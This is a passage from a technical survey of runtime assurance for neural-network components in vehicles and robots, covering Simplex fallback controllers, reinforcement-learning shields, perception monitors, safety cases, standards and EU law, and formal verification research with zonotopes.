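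*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a monitor and a fallback controller to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The learner can make mistakes as long as the instructor still has time to correct them.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. It has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but has no proof, and may be a neural network. The backup controller is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. The decision module, which they also verify, chooses between the two at every control step:

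1. The sensors measure the state of the system.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over only at the next step.
4. If so, the system carries out the proposed command. If not, the backup takes over now.

The backup does not have to do the same job as the advanced controller. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands safely, leaving the inspection unfinished. A backup is harder to find for some systems, such as aeroplanes, which cannot stop in the air the way a car can brake to a standstill.

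### When to switch

The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup, starting from it, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. For a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, with a backup that brakes with deceleration b, this is the same condition as for the car's barrier function in the previous section on controllers:

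d ≥ v²/(2b)

Switching exactly at this limit would be too late, because the decision module checks the state only at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. Let τ be the interval between two checks plus the response time of the brakes, and let a be the car's strongest acceleration. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole time τ. The car then travels vτ + aτ²/2 and reaches the speed v + aτ before it starts to brake. The advanced controller may therefore stay in control only if

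d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at 2 m/s². With 0.1 seconds between checks and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, τ is 0.3 seconds. The right side is 6.1 + 42.4 = 48.5 metres, compared with 40 metres with no delay. If the condition holds at one check and fails at the next, the car still has room to stop whatever commands the network gives, because the condition at the first check allowed for the delay.

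Most systems have no such simple formula. Engineers often shrink the set of recoverable states by a safety margin, calculated from the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the state can change. If the margin is too large, the backup intervenes unnecessarily and the system gains little from the advanced controller. The decision module can also compute the reachable set while the system is running, if the computer is fast enough.

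### Switching back, and backups without a proof

In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their version later returns control to the neural network and retrains the network during operation to correct the behaviour that triggered the switch. They tested it on systems including a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The condition for returning control to the network should be stricter than the condition for letting it keep control, or the two controllers could alternate several times a second. In the example, the decision module could wait until the car has 10 metres more than the formula requires before switching back.

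The backup does not always need a proof either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which the system can always return to the last trajectory it found to be safe. Before each step, the backup plans the commands that would follow the advanced controller's next one, and the decision module checks whether the whole sequence is safe. If it is, the module stores the plan and lets the advanced controller continue. If not, the system carries out the plan stored one step earlier.

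*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably do not collide. The proof depends on the check and the model that predicts how the aircraft move.

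### Shields for learned policies

A shield decides which actions a learned policy may take. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how to compute a shield from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state. The model can leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

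Let r(s, h) be the lowest probability of an accident within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. For an accident state, it is 1. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The smallest of these risks is r(s, h), so a program can calculate the values for one step, then for two, and so on.

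Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian will step onto the road with a probability of 10%. If the pedestrian steps out, the car will hit them in 1% of cases if it brakes now and in half of cases if it accelerates. The risk is therefore 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001 for braking and 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 for accelerating. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield allows the car to brake and blocks it from accelerating.

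The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions or replace a blocked action with an allowed one. When every action exceeds the threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows the safest action and any others that are almost as safe.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone that had to fly past buildings while the wind pushed it off course in 5% of its steps. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, close to the walls. With a shield threshold of 0, it flew all the way round a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from them and learned faster than it did without a shield.

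### Why small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and an overall risk limit of 0.1. At each step, the policy can choose a harmless action or one with an accident risk of 0.1. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the policy could still avoid all risk afterwards. A policy that takes the risky action at all four steps has an accident with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

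Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In one power management benchmark, the probability of reaching a bad state was supposed to stay below 0.01. A shield that limited how much each action could increase the risk never blocked anything, so the probability was 0.479, the same as without a shield. Shields that took earlier choices into account kept the risk to 0.01 and still allowed 79% of the actions.

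They also proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit on total risk without sometimes interfering with policies that already meet it. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, where it can choose either a safe action or one that certainly causes an accident, and the limit on the overall probability of an accident is 50%. A robot that would choose the dangerous action in only one room meets the limit, but one that would choose it in both does not. If the robot is about to take the dangerous action in the first room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action may therefore restrict an acceptable policy, while allowing such actions in both rooms can raise the probability of an accident to 100%.

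### What happens if the model is wrong

The shield's guarantee applies only to the model. If braking on an icy road has a risk of 0.03 but the model gives 0.001, a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it. Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Developers often have to estimate the probabilities from data. If an action has caused no accident in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate allows the action. But with 95% confidence, the trials show only that the risk is below about 3%. A more cautious shield uses this upper limit and blocks the action until it has been tried 299 times without an accident, the number calculated in the section on testing.

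*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields based on simple estimates with shields based on confidence intervals in simulated tasks, including a version of the game Pacman. With few or moderately many samples, the shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety. Those based on confidence intervals achieved it, but the policies earned lower rewards. In one task, the intervals from the smallest samples were too wide to construct a shield.

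An overly cautious shield can also prevent learning, because if it blocks nearly every action, the policy never collects the data that would narrow the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues therefore update the shield during training and also try an optimistic version. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. The optimistic shield lets the policy gather more data but may allow accidents. With both shields, the intervals account only for the limited number of trials, so if all the trials took place on dry roads, the intervals don't cover icy ones.

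### Monitoring the network itself

Simplex and shields both require information about the state of the system. In a car, the distance d may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the decision module treats the road as clear and does not trigger braking. Engineers therefore also monitor the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitoring methods by what they detect, using a network that finds runways during landing as an example.

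Some monitors check whether the system is operating within its operational design domain, for instance whether the weather and the aircraft's position are in the permitted ranges. Experts can easily understand such rules, but a network can still fail under permitted conditions.

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Developers train it on the same kind of images as the main network. It usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Other detectors compare the main network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images.

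A third group of monitors tries to recognise directly when the network is wrong. The simplest uses the network's confidence, usually the output of the softmax function, and rejects anything below a threshold. However, a network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose it computes the scores 2x and x for two classes. Softmax then gives the first class a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 73% for x = 1 and 99.995% for x = 10. If all the training inputs lay between 0 and 1, the network is more confident at x = 10 than at any input it was trained on. *TRIM* (2026), which deals with object detection, adds that when a network misses an object, it may output no detection at all, so there is no confidence value to check.

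### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, developed a monitor at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, together with the car-parts manufacturer DENSO. It records which ReLUs in a layer near the output are active:

1. After training, run the network on all training images again.
2. For each image that it classifies correctly, write down a 1 for every active ReLU in the layer and a 0 for every inactive one.
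3. Store these patterns separately for each class.
4. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. For γ = 1, the pattern 001 also adds 101, 011 and 000.
5. In operation, raise an alarm if the pattern of a new image isn't among those stored for the class that the network chose.

They tested the monitor on a network that misclassified 1.19% of a set of handwritten digits. The last two columns follow from their figures:

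| γ | Images with an alarm | Share of alarms that were justified | Errors detected | False alarms among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

With γ = 2, the monitor rarely raises an alarm, but it misses 84% of the errors. Even its false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. At 30 images per second, the car would brake for no reason about once every eight seconds.

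A variant in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) stores the lowest and highest values each neuron reached during training, instead of a pattern of ones and zeros.

### Detection rates and false alarms

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor called FAME on a perception network in driving scenarios. The monitor detected 29 of the 31 failures (93.5%) that the system itself had not signalled, and it raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper attributes the two missed failures to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but a failure missed for either reason is equally dangerous to the car's passengers.

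Both figures come from small samples. With 95% confidence, the true detection rate for failures like these lies between about 79% and 99%, and the paper gives 3.6% as the upper limit for the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 1% and the network failed in 1 of 1,000 scenarios, 100,000 scenarios would produce about 94 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

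### Why confident errors on familiar inputs escape

Out-of-distribution detectors and activation monitors flag unusual inputs or activations, but a network can also be wrong about an input that looks familiar. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge may produce the same values in the monitored layer as an empty road from the training data. The later layers then output "no pedestrian" with the same confidence as for the empty road. An activation monitor on that layer also has to accept the image, because the values match those of a correctly classified one.

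Monitoring an earlier layer can help, since it may still contain a difference that later layers have lost. *TRIM* reports that earlier layers were more informative than the last one in detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. But if the coat and the hedge look the same in the camera image, no layer can distinguish them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) acknowledges that the activation methods it presents do not deal in detail with familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues point out that the network may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly, which makes the alarm unnecessary.

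### When the monitor uses the same camera

If dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian, neither the network nor a monitor that uses the same image can detect the pedestrian, though the monitor may detect that the image is dirty. The proof for the Simplex car still holds, but it assumes that d is the real distance.

One option is to add an independent sensor, such as a radar, which measures distances without using the camera image. The car could brake if either sensor reports an obstacle. It would then miss fewer obstacles, although heavy rain can still affect both sensors. But it would also brake for false alarms from either one. If each sensor produces a false alarm once every 100 hours, and at different times, the car will brake unnecessarily once every 50 hours. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so a second sensor may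 be unable to check everything that the camera network reports.

Plausibility checks compare the network's outputs with one another over time. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead cannot disappear within a tenth of a second, and a car cannot turn into a bicycle. Such a check needs little computation, but it doesn't help if the network never detected the pedestrian. It also causes false alarms when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. Engineers can avoid some of these by waiting for five suspicious images in a row, but at 30 images per second this takes a sixth of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.3 metres. They have to include this time in τ.

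The car can also drive more slowly when its perception is less reliable. In the example above, it needs 48.5 metres at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If the car can reliably detect obstacles only within 30 metres because of fog, the same formula allows about 55 km/h. A 10-kilometre trip then takes 11 minutes instead of a little over 8. Slowing down gives the network more time to detect a pedestrian, but it does not prevent a collision if the network never detects the pedestrian.

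All three measures reduce availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore assesses monitors by both the safety they add and the availability they cost. False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason endangers the cars behind it. Engineers can let the car react in stages, so that it only slows down after a single suspicious image and makes an emergency stop only if the radar also detects an obstacle. But then the car does not make an emergency stop for a pedestrian whom only the camera detects.

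## How the evidence enters a safety case

A manufacturer that has proofs, test results and monitors still has to convince an assessor that the whole system is safe enough. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Beining (2021), in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, a German think-tank paper on industrial AI, describes its four parts. For a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

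| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On clear days, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |
| Evidence | In a test, it missed 3.2%. |
| Argument | The test images cover all the distances, poses and walking speeds in the ODD, and nobody used them for training, so the result should carry over to the road. |
| Assumptions | The lens is clean, and real pedestrians look like those in the images. |

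An assessor who sees only the test report can't tell what the 3.2% means for the road. The argument and the assumptions connect the test result to the road, and the assessor can dispute each separately. Evidence can also include records of the development process, such as who checked the labels. Beining notes that safety cases are common in the car industry, medical technology and aviation, but stresses that they are neither proofs nor checklists.

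The most widely used guide for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. It takes developers through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and together these arguments form the component's safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that AMLAS arguments are meaningful only in relation to the wider system and its surroundings. For example, a detector that is reliable enough for driver assistance may be far too unreliable for a driverless car.

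### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car does not brake. The ODD is deliberately limited to a country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case consists of 34 documents and data sets.

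The team identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, who may then die, although the driver can still brake. The system may also brake for no reason, which can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

A safety case for such a detector needs at least the following sub-claims. The table shows how far proof, testing and monitoring can support each one:

| Sub-claim | Available support | What rests on judgement |
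|---|---|---|
| 1. The developers know every dangerous way in which the detector can fail. | Expert review | Nearly everything |
| 2. If the detector meets its requirements, the car brakes in time. | Proof with a model of the car, tests on a track | Assumed road grip and speeds |
| 3. The data represent the ODD. | Statistics on distances, poses and light | Whether the list of conditions is complete |
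| 4. The detector stays within its error limits. | Testing | Whether images and labels are good enough |
| 5. Slight noise does not hide a detected pedestrian. | Proof or randomised smoothing, around chosen images | Which images, and how much noise |
| 6. The car's computer gives the same outputs as the tested network. | Tests on that computer, proof for small pieces of code | Which differences matter |
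| 7. The car notices when it leaves the ODD. | Monitoring, with tests of the monitor | Which conditions to monitor |
| 8. The other claims remain true after release. | Monitoring in service | Which changes call for new tests |

The sub-claims depend on one another. If the data do not represent the ODD, the tests for the fourth sub-claim measure error rates under conditions that differ from the ODD, and better proofs for the fifth cannot correct this.

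Borg and colleagues relied on testing and did not attempt proofs, because they considered testing much more mature for networks of this kind. The results on their verification images show how the pieces of evidence interact:

| | Limit | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |

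The network alone produces too many false detections. With the autoencoder it meets both limits, but it misses about 18 times as many pedestrians. Someone has to judge that this trade-off is worthwhile, and the safety argument should include the reasons.

The test also covers few kinds of pedestrians and objects, despite its 208,884 images. They show only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. No calculation can show whether these three are enough to represent everyone who walks along a country road. The only objects the system had to reject were cubes and pyramids. It missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians.

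The car avoided a collision in 23 of 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. In the other two, it detected the pedestrian in the first possible image but had too little room to stop. A more accurate network would not have prevented these collisions, so the second sub-claim needs separate evidence.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is one of the three documents that matter most for a detector in a car. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. It recommends, but does not require, formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four safety levels, and this recommendation was meant for conventional code. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, 2019) notes that the standard does not address the training data, the choice of performance measures or the difficulty of interpreting a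 network.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat may be working exactly as built. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, developers first verify that the system copes with the dangerous scenarios they know. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so it gives developers no reason to study adversarial examples.

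ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends both standards to AI. It was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project. According to its introduction, it gives no detailed instructions because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. In February 2026, ISO (2026) registered proposals for two new documents, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Both were still at the first stage.

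*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the binding requirements. Developers must trace every safety requirement for the AI system to its origin and every data requirement to a safety requirement. They must report to the vehicle's developers if the system works only for some inputs. They must test the component by itself where possible, and again inside the complete AI system, with a criterion for passing each test. The listed requirements do not include a formal proof.

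Hawkins applies them to a detector for British stop signs. The approximately 52,000 images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They also add synthetic rain, because too few of the images show heavy rain. People who took no part in the development assemble the verification data. To check the effect of fog, Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification. The detector meets its accuracy requirement up to half of the haze scale. Proof is therefore acceptable evidence in this case, but a developer could have submitted tests alone.

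### Standards for other sectors, and aviation

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), applies to all industries. It distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The second case includes the Simplex architecture. As a technical report, the document gives information but sets no requirements.

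Part 1 of the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will contain requirements for the same three uses, and engineers are to apply it together with the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at the German standards institute DIN. The series will also consider how security threats affect safety, according to the British standards body BSI. The series is not finished, but the comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

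The published standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a network is robust, according to the summary in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Developers who choose proof can follow it, but the standard does not require developers to use proof.

In aviation, formal methods can contribute to the evidence for EASA's "learning assurance", but applicants may propose other means. EASA initially keeps learned components below the highest assurance levels, which would require evidence that nobody can yet produce.

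### What European law demands

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many safety components, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act also requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the system, including the data and metrics used, and contain signed test reports.

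The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or how to demonstrate it, so a provider could submit a proof, a statistical test or both. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management or the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

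These duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes new rules under its vehicle and aviation laws. The maker of a pedestrian detector will therefore encounter them through vehicle approval, if at all.

As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network whose weights the manufacturer freezes before delivery. The regulation also requires that machines with such behaviour never act outside their defined task and space. For a mobile robot, engineers could meet part of this requirement with a conventional monitor that stops the robot at a boundary, and they could prove without analysing the network that the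 monitor works.

### What assessors have to decide

Neither the standards nor the laws prescribe a method, so an assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, rather than just check that the manufacturer carried out the right procedure. Beining found no agreed criteria for when the evidence is sufficient, so two competent assessors could reach different decisions about the same safety case.

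SMIRK shows why the evidence in a safety case has to be read closely. One written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images to contain two or more pedestrian misses. The test report, however, uses a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, the result on the verification images was 2.3%, which passes the test but violates the requirement. Borg and colleagues had put both their requirements and their data specification through formal inspections, and they still conclude that the system meets all its requirements.

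Testing companies want to standardise at least part of this work. Munich-based TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems without access to their weights and reports results with confidence limits. According to QuantPi, a notified body for machinery has recognised its evidence. Both companies sell such services, so their announcement is not independent evidence that the approach works. A confidence limit is more informative than an accuracy figure alone, but the assessor still has to ask where the test images came from and who labelled them.

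### Can the evidence add up to a failure rate?

Supporters of quantified assurance want a safety case to end in a numerical result. Regulators often state acceptable risk as a number, such as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in civil aviation. Hawkins's example also starts with a number, the count of missed stop signs that a vehicle analysis allows per 1,000 miles. Engineers use it to derive a limit for each sign and then for each image.

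Breaking a risk into factors can also make it testable. For a car with a camera, a radar and an attentive driver, the accident rate is

(dangerous encounters per hour) × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera does) × P(driver fails to brake, given that both do)

With 0.001 encounters per hour and probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Testing that rate directly would take 30 million accident-free hours. Engineers can test the third factor, the probability that the radar fails when the camera does, with far less effort. If the radar works in 29 cases in which the camera fails, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 10% of such cases. Collecting 29 cases takes about 2,900 encounters. However, if engineers combine three limits with 95% confidence each, all three are guaranteed to hold together with only 85% confidence.

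A detector's errors in successive images can coincide, as a camera's and a radar's can in heavy rain. Hawkins's detector must recognise a stop sign in 95% of images. Suppose the car overlooks a sign only if the detector misses it five times in a row. With a detector that just meets the 95% requirement, the car overlooks one sign in 3.2 million if the errors are independent, but one in 20 if all the errors occur on the same few dirty signs.

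SMIRK's results suggest that such clusters occur. With the autoencoder, the system missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, roughly 0.4% of the five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 2.3%, about six times as high.

Engineers can measure such dependence, at least in principle. It is much harder to quantify the possibility that the argument itself is wrong. Let F be a failure in one encounter and A the statement that all the assumptions hold. Then

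P(F) = P(A) · P(F | A) + P(not A) · P(F | not A)

Suppose the evidence shows a failure probability of one in a billion per encounter if the assumptions hold. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the ODD omits an important condition, in which case the system fails once in 1,000 encounters. The total failure probability is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Further tests under the same assumptions would hardly change this total, and even a proof would only reduce the one-in-a-billion part to zero. The 1% is a matter of judgement, since no experiment measures how likely engineers are to have overlooked a condition.

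The same doubt affects a modest claim much less. If the evidence shows a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the system would fail ten times as often under the forgotten condition, the total failure probability rises by only 9%.

This is the main reason for preferring a structured qualitative argument. Its supporters want to state each assumption openly instead of hiding it in a number that looks precise. Beining adds that learned components often cannot reach the failure probabilities that safety standards demand, but that using them can still make sense if they reduce a risk people accept today. For example, when the emergency braking system SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, as long as the driver hasn't come to rely on it. Unnecessary braking is a new danger, so the argument has to treat it more strictly.

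Regulators can't estimate how many accidents to expect from a qualitative argument alone, and a well-written one may persuade an assessor despite weak evidence. Such an argument also needs numbers, because without limits such as SMIRK's 7%, nobody could say whether the detector had passed its tests. But supporters of quantification must concede that they can't calculate whether the data represent the ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

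Partial evidence can support a claim of a modest failure rate if engineers measure how the errors depend on one another. It can't credibly support a failure rate of one in a billion for a neural network that processes camera images, because even a small doubt about the operational design domain (ODD) outweighs all the test evidence. If a system needs such a low rate, engineers have to get it from a part they can specify completely, such as a verified backup controller with its own sensors.

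## German university research on proof

German university groups mostly work on the parts of a system that engineers can specify completely, such as a controller with a few inputs or a policy in a model with known probabilities.

### Curved enclosures in Munich

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich develops the verification tool CORA. In the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA still used polynomial zonotopes for closed loops.

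Polynomial zonotopes help when one value depends nonlinearly on another. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the next state of a system is x² + u, and a network computes the command u = −0.9x². The next state is then 0.1x², which lies between 0 and 0.1. Interval bounds show only that x² lies between 0 and 1 and u between −0.9 and 0, which gives a range of −0.9 to 1 for the next state. An ordinary zonotope gives the same range. It can represent only linear combinations of unknowns, so x² becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and the network's output becomes −0.45 − 0.45e₂, which loses the fact that e₁ and e₂ both depend on x.

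A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the unknowns. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, define it as all points of the form

c + Σᵢ gᵢ · (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) + Σⱼ hⱼβⱼ

where c, gᵢ and hⱼ are fixed, the exponents E are whole numbers, and every α and β lies between −1 and 1. An α can occur in several terms, which is how the set records dependencies. Each β occurs in only one term and usually stands for an approximation error. In the example, x is α and x² is α², so the next state is 0.1α² and the bound is exact.

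ReLUs do not compute squares, but a curve can follow a ReLU more closely than a straight line. For p = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the method can use the curve 0.25(x + 1)². The ReLU never lies above it and at most 0.25 below it, whereas the zonotope strip for the same ReLU is 0.5 high. For the small network s = p − q from the section on proof methods, the curves give

s ≤ 0.25(x + 1)² − 0.125(x + 1)² + 0.28 ≤ 0.78

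Ordinary zonotopes gave 0.875 and optimised linear bounds 0.75, so the gain for a single network can be small. The gain is larger in closed loops, where the state and the command share the same unknowns. In 2022, the method verified one version of the adaptive cruise control benchmark in 2 seconds, compared with 312 and 1,512 seconds for two other tools. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so the computers may have differed.

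Squaring makes the formulas grow quickly. Ten terms can become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. The method therefore merges terms or uses straight strips for some layers. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification Using Sensitivity Analysis*, automate the choice of where to add precision. Their tool starts with coarse bounds, estimates how strongly each neuron's error affects the output, and refines the neurons whose errors affect it most. It would refine a neuron with an error of 0.25 that later layers magnify fourfold before one with an error of 0.5 that they shrink to a tenth.

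### Discarding inputs that are already safe

For single networks, the group has found a way to avoid many case splits. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use the fact that a zonotope describes a network's inputs and outputs with the same unknowns, so a condition on the output also restricts the input.

The network s shows how this works. A counterexample to the property needs an output above 0.6. With x between −1 and 1, the zonotope formula was

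s = 0.25x + 0.1875 + 0.25e₁ − 0.1875e₂

The two error terms can add at most 0.4375, so s can exceed 0.6 only if

0.25x > 0.6 − 0.1875 − 0.4375 = −0.025

So x must be above −0.1. The verifier discards all smaller inputs and recalculates the zonotope for x between −0.1 and 1. The strips are now narrower, and the same calculation shows that x must be above 0.62. For x between 0.62 and 1, both ReLUs are active and s is exactly 0.5. No counterexample remains, so the verifier has proved the property without a split, while branch and bound with zonotopes needed two.

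With more inputs, the condition can cut off corners of the input set. In the paper's example with two unknowns, an output can be unsafe only if β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which leaves one eighth of the original square to check.

Koller and colleagues measured the effect on two competition benchmarks:

| | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | safeNLP, without | safeNLP, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sub-problems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
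| Longest running time | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Queries settled | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Each round takes longer, but the verifier needs fewer rounds. The shared unknowns also help it find counterexamples, because it can trace the worst point of the output enclosure back to an input and run the network on that input. On safeNLP, this method found 647 counterexamples within 50 rounds, compared with 257 for a common gradient-based attack.

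### Training with zonotopes

Networks with small output sets are easier to verify, so the group also uses zonotopes in training. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose the outputs for all images within a distance ε of a training image and minimise

(1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖

Here L measures the distance from the centre c of the enclosure Y to the correct answer t, and ‖Y‖ measures the size of the enclosure. Developers choose τ between 0 and 1 to balance accuracy against robustness. Interval-bound training corrects the network according to the worst output in the enclosure, whereas set-based training calculates a separate correction for every point in the enclosure, pulling the points towards the centre.

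The table compares it with interval-bound training and with TRADES, which trains on adversarial examples. The first figure is the share of test images classified correctly. The second is the share for which a single zonotope calculation, without splitting, also proved robustness.

| Images and ε | TRADES | Interval bounds | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.4% / 0% | 97.8% / 95.6% | 98.8% / 95.9% |
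| House numbers, 0.01 | 91.3% / 0% | 72.3% / 46.9% | 82.7% / 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0% / 0% | 46.5% / 36.8% | 63.9% / 37.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1% / 0% | 9.6% / 2.9% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

Set-based training reduces accuracy less than training with interval bounds, but it does not consistently make more images verifiable. Its lead of 0.3 percentage points on the digits is smaller than the variation between training runs, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 image classes, the proofs almost always fail. The TRADES results are zero because the quick check was too coarse; the TRADES digit network withstood attacks on 98.4% of the images.

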